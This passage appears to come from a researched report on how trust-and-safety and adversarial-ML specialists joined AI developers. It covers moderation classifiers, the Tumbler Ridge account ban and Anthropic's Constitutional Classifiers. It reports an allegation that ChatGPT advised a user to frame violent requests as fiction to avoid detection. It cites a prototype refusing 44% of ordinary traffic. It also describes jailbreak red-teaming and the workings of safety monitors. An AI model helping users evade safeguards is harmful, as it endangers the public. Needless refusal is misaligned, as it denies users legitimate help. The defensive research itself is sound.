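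The work may explain these choices. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* describes the aim as making models behave in robust and safe ways more precisely. Skill in training large models may be as useful for that as skill in breaking them.

### Carlini's reasons for leaving Google DeepMind

Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update* on 5 March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years at the company and would join Anthropic for a year. He explained his move more fully than most people in either profession have explained theirs.

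He objected to DeepMind's restrictions on publishing. He believed that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity and lawyerly hedging. After Google merged Brain into DeepMind, he wrote, the leaders didn't share these beliefs, and getting papers approved became much harder. He had managed to publish only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules. He said he had no quarrel with his colleagues or immediate managers. He kept the details of his complaints private, and his account doesn't include DeepMind's side, so an outsider can't tell how unreasonable the restrictions were.

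Carlini had considered founding a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, and had briefly thought of applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because a researcher at a company that trains large models can influence the models' design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising people. He could leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, whereas a nonprofit would have needed him for two or three years.

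Before deciding, he spent well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers. He concluded that the company kept its work on training better models private but thought safety research should be shared, because everyone needed to be safe. He acknowledged that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether another applicant would get the same assurances, and he advised readers never to trust a company completely.

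Unlike Yoel Roth's staff at Twitter, Carlini left a secure job by choice, which he acknowledged was a privilege. He planned to continue the same research at his new employer. Google DeepMind still had people from neighbouring fields, including Rodriguez, who leads research in its Frontier & AGI Security Group. He had earlier built the US Defense Department's AI red team at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, where he co-created ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems.

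### Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team

Anthropic founded its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, shortly after it released Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers according to written rules. In its announcement, Anthropic named Mrinank Sharma as leader and listed nine other members. The team would study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and ways of monitoring models for misuse and misalignment.

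The announcement did not describe the earlier careers of the ten people it named. At least six of them, including Sharma, Meg Tong and Jerry Wei, had co-written the paper on the classifiers. Sharma and Tong had also led a 2023 Anthropic paper on chatbots' habit of flattering their users, which has little to do with attackers. Erik Jones had a background closer to adversarial machine learning. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had published a method that automatically searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Carlini was not on the list. Anthropic seems to have formed the team largely from people it already employed.

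More importantly, Anthropic announced that the researchers would work closely with its broader Safeguards organisation, which builds safety mechanisms into the product and maintains the rules for users. Former platform staff such as Vinay Rao and Alex Sanderford did that sort of work. Anthropic expected the researchers to help write threat models and to learn quickly whether their ideas worked on real traffic.

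Anthropic kept hiring for this work after it began applying ASL-3, a stricter set of protections, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A recruiting notice on an online forum, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, described the classifiers and probes that the Safeguards team built to run over every Opus conversation. (A probe looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity.) The openings were for machine learning experts at several levels of seniority, including managers.

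Javier Rando took a more academic route to Anthropic. He was the lead author of the paper that called robustness to pixel changes a toy problem, and he wrote his doctorate at ETH Zurich under Florian Tramèr, one of Carlini's regular collaborators. In the summer of 2024 he interned on Meta's safety and trust team for generative AI. At Anthropic he tries to identify new threats, including poisoned training data and language models' growing ability to carry out attacks. The latter is closer to cybersecurity than to safeguards.

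Rando had the same training as Carlini and joined the same company, but his motives differ somewhat. As a doctoral student, he wrote on his profile page for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks, that controlling AI more intelligent than people could be one of the hardest problems of the coming decades. Carlini said in 2025 that he didn't expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he was quite uncertain.

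### Meta and Virtue AI

In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the start-up Virtue AI, along with other Virtue staff. Virtue sold companies automated red-teaming and guardrails that check a model's behaviour while it runs. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), an internal memo said that safety was "foundational" as Meta shipped AI products to billions of people and built more capable agents. Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab.

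Commentators also saw a political reason. The US government had just restricted Anthropic from supplying its newest models to foreign nationals, reportedly because it feared people would misuse them for cyberattacks. Social Media Today suggested that Virtue's specialists would help Meta satisfy regulators. The part of Meta's memo that Axios quoted was about users and agents.

Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reported on 2 October that Meta was letting go of the employees it had recently hired from the start-up. A Meta spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said that the labs remained focused on safety. Before Meta hired its staff, Virtue had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST, so it had served more developers as an outside supplier than its founders did as Meta employees.

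### Kolter, OpenAI's board and Gray Swan

Zico Kolter has taken on outside roles at OpenAI while still heading the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. On 8 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that he was joining its board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee, and cited his work on the robustness of classifiers and on automated ways to test it. According to Carnegie Mellon, the committee makes recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all OpenAI projects. Kolter was chairing it by 2025 and still was in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

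Kolter is also a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, a security company, according to Datadog's speaker biography *Zico Kolter*. Gray Swan's business includes testing developers' models for weaknesses. If OpenAI buys that service, Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees its safety, has a financial interest in one of its suppliers.

Some safety researchers wondered whether Zico Kolter, a robustness specialist, was the right choice for OpenAI's board. The forum post *Zico Kolter Joins OpenAI’s Board of Directors* mentions his good reputation in adversarial robustness and a well-known attack on chatbots that he co-authored. But its writer could find no work by him on extreme risks, and noted that he hadn't signed a 2023 open letter about the danger of extinction from AI. Searching for public statements is a crude way to test what somebody believes, but the doubt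 was fair about the field as a whole, whose members had mostly studied attackers.

Open Philanthropy had funded both Kolter and Mądry, and within a few years both held influential posts at OpenAI. It is impossible to tell whether the grants helped them get these posts, since both were prominent anyway.

### Was this a migration?

These are the moves for which the previous job, the new one and some statement of purpose are all public.

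| Date | Person | Previous post | New team | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Aleksander Mądry | Professor, MIT | Preparedness, OpenAI (head) | Track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks |
| November 2023 | Eric Wallace | Doctoral student, Berkeley | OpenAI; now co-leads Alignment Training | Make language models safer, more robust and more private |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | Professor, Carnegie Mellon (post kept) | OpenAI board, Safety and Security Committee | Advise on critical safety and security decisions |
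| After summer 2024 | Javier Rando | Doctoral student, ETH Zurich | Anthropic | Identify emerging threat models |
| March 2025 | Nicholas Carlini | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Continue research on adversarial machine learning |
| By 2025 | Saachi Jain | Doctoral student, MIT | Safety training, OpenAI (leader) | Train models to be safe and reliable |
| By March 2026 | Christopher Choquette-Choo | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Alignment, OpenAI | Find and reduce privacy and security harms |
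| June 2026 | Bo Li and Dawn Song | Founders, Virtue AI | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Keep AI products safe, reliable and trustworthy |
| June 2026 | Sanmi Koyejo | Founder, Virtue AI | FAIR, Meta | As for Li and Song |

"Migration" overstates these moves. Of the ten people, only Mądry went directly from a professorship to a staff job at a developer. Wallace, Jain and Rando came from doctoral programmes, and large technology companies had been hiring machine learning graduates for years. Carlini and Choquette-Choo moved from one developer to another. Kolter stayed at his university, and the Virtue founders had already been selling security to developers. But the range of jobs open to such people did widen after 2022, since a graduate with Wallace's interests could now defend a product that millions of people used.

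The researchers who moved generally did not take over the teams they joined. Weng joined OpenAI in 2018, before it had a product, and rose to lead Safety Systems. Heidecke, who succeeded her in 2024, had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Jain became interim head when Heidecke left in July 2026, according to both PYMNTS and Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Of the three, only Jain trained in a leading robustness group.

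Papers and homepages probably make the field's part in this work look more academic than it is. Carlini pointed out that every company also has people who build what researchers already know to be good practice into the product. These people seldom publish, so a security engineer who moved from a bank's fraud team to work on Anthropic's classifiers would hardly appear in these sources.

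## Which methods did trust-and-safety staff bring, and what do these miss?

Trust-and-safety staff brought AI developers the cycle they had run on platforms of writing rules, detecting violations, enforcing the rules and using hard cases to improve them. At Anthropic, one team covers the whole cycle. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its Safeguards staff write the usage policy, advise the people who train the model, test new models before release, enforce the policy while customers use them, and look for new kinds of abuse.

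A rule against threats and support for violence shows the steps. OpenAI has published how it built classifiers for a rule like this, and later had to explain to the Canadian government why it hadn't told the police about a user who broke this kind of rule.

### Writing the rule and labelling examples

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifiers behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, which was free to firms using the company's models, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*. The paper divides the text OpenAI wanted to catch into five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three of these had grades. For violence, "V2" meant extremely graphic violence, "V1" threats or support for violence, and "V0" neutral depictions, which were allowed.

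The grades let a developer treat a call to kill an ethnic group differently from an insult about its honesty. They also reduced disagreement among annotators, who label examples by hand. Context remained a problem, and the researchers acknowledged that their scheme counts "I will kill you" as violence even though it might be harmless in a story.

OpenAI found annotators through outside vendors and gave them written instructions. It then held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous texts, including those its auditors and the annotators disagreed on. It also rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

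Raw agreement is a poor measure of annotators' accuracy when harmful content is rare. If one message in 1,000 is a threat, an annotator who marks everything harmless will agree with a perfect auditor 99.9% of the time. So in each category the auditors checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful, to find false alarms, and 10 that the current classifier rated as probably harmful, to estimate what annotators had missed. They used the results to calculate an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

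Anthropic now also asks outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health to test the wording of its rules. They put difficult prompts to its models, and staff compare the answers with the policy. Before the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, to find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent users to reliable sources.

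### Teaching a model to apply the rule

Harmful messages are so rare that a developer struggles to collect enough of them to train a classifier. Among prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. An annotator who read 10,000 random prompts would find about four involving self-harm and one or two containing hateful threats.

The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the texts that people label next. They chose some texts at random, some because they scored high for harm, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In each of an experiment's three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 real samples and the researchers sent about 2,000 of them for labelling. About 40% of the chosen texts warranted at least one harm label, compared with 3.4% of random ones.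 For violence, the shares were 9.92% and 0.48%.

OpenAI compared its finished classifier with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores toxic comments. The comparison used a measure that summarises precision and recall across all possible cut-offs, with 1 as a perfect score. On public texts that OpenAI had labelled by its own rules, its classifier scored 0.74 for violence and Perspective scored 0.52. On Jigsaw's data Perspective scored higher, for example 0.75 to 0.61 on threats, although the two companies' categories didn't match exactly. A classifier does best on the rules it was trained on, so a company that uses another company's classifier also adopts that company's policy.

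Early versions of the 2022 classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful and gave high hate scores to anything containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The team reduced the bias with 69,000 artificial examples, but could not remove it. The classifier also handled disguised spellings badly, and only about 5% of its training texts were in languages other than English.

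Dave Willner, whom OpenAI had hired six months before the paper appeared, is neither an author nor among the people thanked. The researchers cite YouTube's and Reddit's moderation systems. They may have learned the profession's methods mostly from published work, so a developer's use of a method doesn't prove that a former platform employee brought it.

Willner appears in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). In the method it describes, a policy expert writes a rule and labels a small set of examples, called a golden set. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the expert's answers. Where the labels differ, the expert asks GPT-4 for its reasons, finds the ambiguous wording in the rule and rewrites it. The expert repeats these steps until satisfied. The developer can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier.

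OpenAI claimed that using GPT-4 for content moderation cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours and spared moderators some of the distress of reading abuse. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* called some of the claims questionable and warned against assuming that AI would solve moderation. OpenAI also wanted people to keep checking the results. OpenAI (2024) still listed GPT-4 moderation among its safety practices in May 2024.

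### Models that read the rule

OpenAI later replaced general-purpose GPT-4 with models trained specifically for content moderation. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which takes a written rule and a piece of content, reasons about how the rule applies, and gives a verdict. A conventional classifier has to infer the rule from labelled examples, so it must be retrained whenever the rule changes. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

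OpenAI still uses conventional classifiers, but in a smaller role. For self-harm and biology, models like those behind the Moderation endpoint quickly flag potentially relevant content with high recall, and Safety Reasoner examines what they flag. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. In some 2025 launches, this safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

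In October 2025, after months of work with ROOST, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that anyone could download. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST as a $27 million nonprofit for platforms without access to expensive safety tools. Vinay Rao, who joined ROOST after leaving Anthropic, praised the model for letting organisations use their own definitions of harm.

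ROOST and OpenAI also wrote OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which recommends organising a rule like a trust and safety policy guide, with instructions, definitions, descriptions of what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It also advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and to tell the model to send ambiguous cases to a person. The best length seems to be 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). People who could write clear manuals for moderators could now apply that platform experience directly to writing them for a classifier.

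In one OpenAI test, a model had to apply several rules to each text and was counted as correct only if it got all of them right. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), Safety Reasoner did this 52.2% of the time, the larger open model 46.3%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 43.2%. OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the new models are slow and expensive to run on all content.

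### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic runs several classifiers during a conversation, each a version of Claude prompted or further trained to detect a different kind of harm. If one detects an apparent attempt to write malware, the system can steer the answer by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that guides its behaviour. In a few kinds of cases, it can stop Claude from answering. Staff also investigate patterns across an account and may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

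Anthropic's job advertisement *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) sought someone to handle influence operations, election interference and the surveillance of individuals. The analyst would design review procedures, read flagged material and tell the policy team where real cases had exposed gaps in the rules. The job might require weekend work around major elections. Anthropic's recruitment system files it under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

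In another advertisement, Anthropic sought a *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement* to keep records of decisions and precedents, much as Twitter's staff did, and pass findings back to the people who write rules and build detectors. The role dealt with customers who used Claude to train competing AI systems, so the cycle protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, as anti-fraud work did at eBay.

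Users get little information when bans and appeals go wrong. The Russian-language article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) collected complaints from November 2026 about sudden bans from ChatGPT. One customer said OpenAI had rejected two appeals automatically, one of them in about a minute. Nobody has verified the complaints, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many people it had banned or how many bans were mistakes. Platforms have had the same trouble with appeals for years, but a banned ChatGPT user can also lose years of notes and conversations.

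### What changed between platforms and chatbots

On a social network, the company decides which of its users' posts to remove. In a chatbot conversation, the company's own model writes the replies, so a rule on violence has to cover what the model may answer as well as what a user may ask.

AI developers can also retrain the model that produces harmful content, a remedy that platforms such as Facebook lacked because their users wrote the content. When Anthropic's Safeguards staff find harmful answers, they can ask the training teams to adjust the reward model, which scores answers during training. They also brought in ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, to advise on conversations about self-harm. Anthropic wanted Claude to discuss the subject carefully, without refusing to talk or misjudging what the user meant.

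Trust and safety teams historically reacted to incidents, for example by removing posts that users had flagged, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). Chatbot conversations are private, so developers lose the important information that such reports provided. Someone who receives a threat on a social network can report it, but the target of a threat typed into ChatGPT doesn't know it exists. Platforms had the same difficulty with direct messages, and almost everything on a chatbot resembles a direct message. The developer therefore depends on automated detection, which has to process private conversations. Anthropic tries to limit the intrusion by grouping conversations into broad topics when it measures how people use Claude.

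A developer can also act before anyone sees an answer. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner checks images and videos in steps as a model produces them and can block them before they are finished. Platforms screened some uploads before publication by comparing them with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and Anthropic does the same with images its users upload. But platforms dealt with most abusive posts after publication, when users could at least see that their post was gone. When Anthropic steers an answer, the user may not realise it has intervened, and so be unable to appeal.

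### Rules that follow the harm

The five categories of 2022 came from harms that social media companies already knew. They didn't include help with chemical weapons or computer viruses, or a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held workshops with 43 trust-and-safety experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. These topics were priorities in the profession's literature, and all predate chatbots. The participants expected generative AI to help attackers first and defenders later.

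Developers can reply that they now look for risks before anyone is harmed. Anthropic writes threat models for weapons and cyberattacks and works with governments and companies to test whether a new model would make an attack easier. Before it released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests suggested that the tool could increase spam, so the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Models that can apply written rules also shorten the delay between noticing a harm and acting on it.

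These are real improvements, but the spam example is weaker evidence than it seems because spam was an old problem for the profession. Safeguards staff who look for familiar abuse in a new product will probably find it, but applying rules faster doesn't help them anticipate new kinds of harm.

### Judging one message at a time

The 2022 classifier scored each text separately, and moderators have traditionally judged posts the same way. This works badly when the harm lies in a pattern across many texts. One request to a chatbot for a short comment about petrol prices in the voice of an Ohio farmer is harmless, but 5,000 similar requests from one account, each with a different invented person, probably indicate an influence operation.

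Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to look for misuse at the level of the account. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together. The company uses the method to monitor the computer-operating tool and possible cyberattacks, and says it can expose influence operations whose individual messages look innocent. The method could still miss misuse, since a summary may omit a detail that matters only alongside details from other days.

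OpenAI's tests show how much safer a model can look when it is tested on simple requests. On OpenAI's older benchmark, the larger of its general-purpose open models avoided unsafe answers to every request for help with violent crime. On a newer benchmark, which resembles real use and consists mostly of conversations with several turns, it avoided them 81.7% of the time. OpenAI deliberately made the newer benchmark harder, so the length of the conversations can't explain the whole difference.

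Looking at whole accounts has its own limit, because a person can open another one.

### Slow harms

Emotional reliance is harder for this method to detect than spam or threats. A lonely teenager might talk to a chatbot for four hours every evening and gradually stop seeing friends. Each message could be kind and each answer sensible, so annotators would find nothing to label. Even if they read the whole history, they would have to agree on when comfort becomes dependence, and that boundary is much vaguer than the one between a threat and a news report.

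Trust-and-safety staff have some experience with harm that builds slowly. Those who work on child safety deal with grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust over many conversations that may each look innocent. But grooming involves an offender, whom a platform can ban and report. When a user becomes too attached to a chatbot, the other party is the developer's own product, and banning the user may take away that person's only companionship.

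Henry Fraser, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, made a similar point about extremism in Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), saying that the problem was "not just content" but "relationship dynamics". He was commenting on a tool that ThroughLine was developing to direct users with violent extremist tendencies to support, partly through a special chatbot. ThroughLine already connects distressed ChatGPT users with 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

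Its founder, Elliot Taylor, warned against simply ending such conversations. If a person confides a crisis to an AI and it shuts the conversation down, he said, nobody else knows what happened and the person may still have no support. Developers now study these problems across many users. Anthropic has used its topic groups to research the emotional effects of Claude, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. Such studies can change how a model answers people in general, but an enforcement analyst can't easily use them to decide what to do about one person.

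### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school. Ten days later OpenAI disclosed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" and had not told the police, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

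The early steps of the cycle had worked, since OpenAI's systems detected the account and staff reviewed it. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) repeated a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

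OpenAI set a higher standard for referring an account than for banning it. A referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company found no credible or imminent planning. It said that reporting too readily could also do harm, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting private conversations raises privacy concerns.

This argument has some force. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and five of the users will go on to attack somebody. If it reports all 10,000 to the police, recall is 100% but precision is 0.05%, and the police have to look into 9,995 people who would have hurt nobody. If reviewers report only the 100 most alarming accounts and these include two of the five, precision rises to 2% and recall falls to 40%. Any threshold for such a rare event will miss some attackers or expose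 many harmless people to the police, and usually both.

The word "imminent" caused a separate problem. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who was sure the user was dangerous might have judged in June that the danger was not immediate. The standard suits a user who is typing on the way to a school, but it is poorly suited to an attack prepared over a long period. It also left OpenAI with no step between closing an account and calling the police.

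The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded her ChatGPT ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the shooting, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. She had also posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters, CityNews reported. A reviewer looking only at her ChatGPT account would not have seen those posts.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter on 26 February. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban for violence (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures in response to Canada*, 2026). She also wrote that under its "enhanced law enforcement referral protocol" OpenAI would report the June 2025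 account if it discovered the account now (quoted in MobileSyrup, 2026).

So OpenAI had lowered its threshold, at least for a case like this one. Global News asked when it made the changes and got no answer, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI revised the rule before the shooting or because of it. The company also promised to keep examining how it judges imminent and credible risk, and to be more open about its reports to the police.

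Solomon wanted more, and in March he asked OpenAI to reconsider, for possible referral, every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). By September OpenAI had reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but Solomon's office said it would be "premature" to call these measures sufficient, as Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reported. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, had argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should disclose more about how they handle such cases, rather than report more of them to the police.

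British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September, claiming that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Nobody can know whether that is true without knowing what the police would have found and been able to do in 2025. The province also alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product, a claim that doesn't depend on whether OpenAI called the police.

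Three days later, the American magazine Mother Jones alleged, in an article summarised by CityNews' *'Horrifying'* (2026), that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to present violent requests as fiction to avoid detection, and had answered questions about the effects of a gun once she called them hypothetical. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT's own answers helped her exploit the weakness that Markov and colleagues had acknowledged in 2022, when they noted that fiction can make a threat harmless, and a lower referral threshold would have fixed only part of the problem.

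Since February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been trying to get the conversations and the policies behind OpenAI's decisions. The office is also investigating whether the chatbot's responses could "influence behaviour". In September it ordered OpenAI to produce the documents, and by 30 October the company had asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

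## Which methods did adversarial researchers bring, and what do these miss?

Adversarial researchers attack a system themselves to try to find its weaknesses first, whereas trust-and-safety staff often learn what a rule misses when somebody gets around it. The researchers brought five habits to AI developers: writing down a threat model, assuming the attacker knows the defence, adapting their attacks to the defence, reporting the worst result as well as the average, and publishing failures.

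Few companies found these habits very useful before chatbots. *Ares* (2022), a paper on simulated contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but said the subject looked "futuristic". *Ares* attributes this partly to academic threat models, which gave practitioners little reason to worry.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company described in January 2025 and rebuilt a year later, show all five habits at work in a product.

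### Choosing the attacker

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began *Constitutional Classifiers* with a threat model in which a person without scientific training wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They reasoned that this person would need detailed, specific help with most of the steps, and that the answers would have to be reliable because a novice can't check them. A universal jailbreak provides all of this and a single lucky answer provides little of it, so the team set out to prevent universal jailbreaks and accepted that some smaller failures would remain.

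Anthropic also had a practical reason to choose this target. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its shorter account of the work, the company explained that its policy allowed it to release a model with dangerous knowledge of weapons if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and that it hoped the classifiers would do this for future models. The attack study was partly practice for a release test, and three months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind.

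### How written rules become a classifier

The researchers first write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the system should block or allow. Anthropic's simplest example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The chemical weapons version forbids help with obtaining, making or spreading the most dangerous chemicals covered by an international treaty, and with evading controls on their sale. It allows high-school chemistry, the safe storage of household chemicals and the chemistry of fireworks.

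A version of Claude that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions on every item in both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software produces more examples from these by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions and answers collected from contractors.

They train two classifiers on this material. The first checks the user's input. The second reads Claude's answer as it appears and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The researchers train this second classifier by comparing each estimate with a single label for the whole text, so it learns to recognise a dangerous answer from its first few sentences.

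Stopping a harmful answer early matters because the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, the text shown before the system stopped the answer was harmful in 1.17% of attempts.

### Paying strangers to attack

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report faults in a company's systems, and is common in software security. Anthropic ran one for a prototype of the classifiers through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them made a serious attempt. The team told them how the system was built, as the second habit requires. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the system to answer all ten.

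To judge the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer the same questions and listed the key points in its replies. A language model checked how many of these points each tester's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. For most of the programme, testers who submitted a report learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

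Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months trying to get past the model's safeguards. The estimate comes from usage logs and the testers' own accounts of their hours, and the plausible range is about 3,200 to 7,400, so Anthropic claims only "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even with half the detail the unguarded model gave, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best tester got only six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

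One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in how Anthropic had installed the system, and the classifiers had worked as intended. Testers also did better by exploiting the grading than by getting past the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues published both findings, and also reported that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a product anyone could sell.

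The team then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons alone and tested it automatically. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and running the model cost 23.7% more.

Automated attacks test a system less well than people do, so Anthropic put a system guarded against questions about chemical weapons online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to break it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight such questions. The system held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

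Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real life. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and repaired the weakness. Both points are fair, but the top prize was $20,000, and a terrorist group might spend much more time and money than a prize of that size would attract.

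### The 2026 successor

Outside testers then continued to attack the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers made 695,000 attempts and found 13 serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers took 27 hours on average to find one of these.

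In the first of three changes, Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

Second, it split the checking into two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computing time, because the user never sees it.

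The third change replaced the small classifier with a probe, which uses numbers that Claude already computes while writing. For each token, the probe multiplies these numbers, ψ, by learned weights, W, and adds a constant, b, to get a score, z = W·ψ + b. A high score means the text is probably harmful. In training, the researchers average scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged. If the running score gets too high, the larger classifier checks the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

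Cunningham and colleagues compared the four systems. The computing cost of each safeguard is shown relative to the two-classifier design.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
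| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. Its refusal figure comes from a month in which it classified real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the background. Anthropic estimates that the system uses about 1% as much computing power as running Claude Opus 4.

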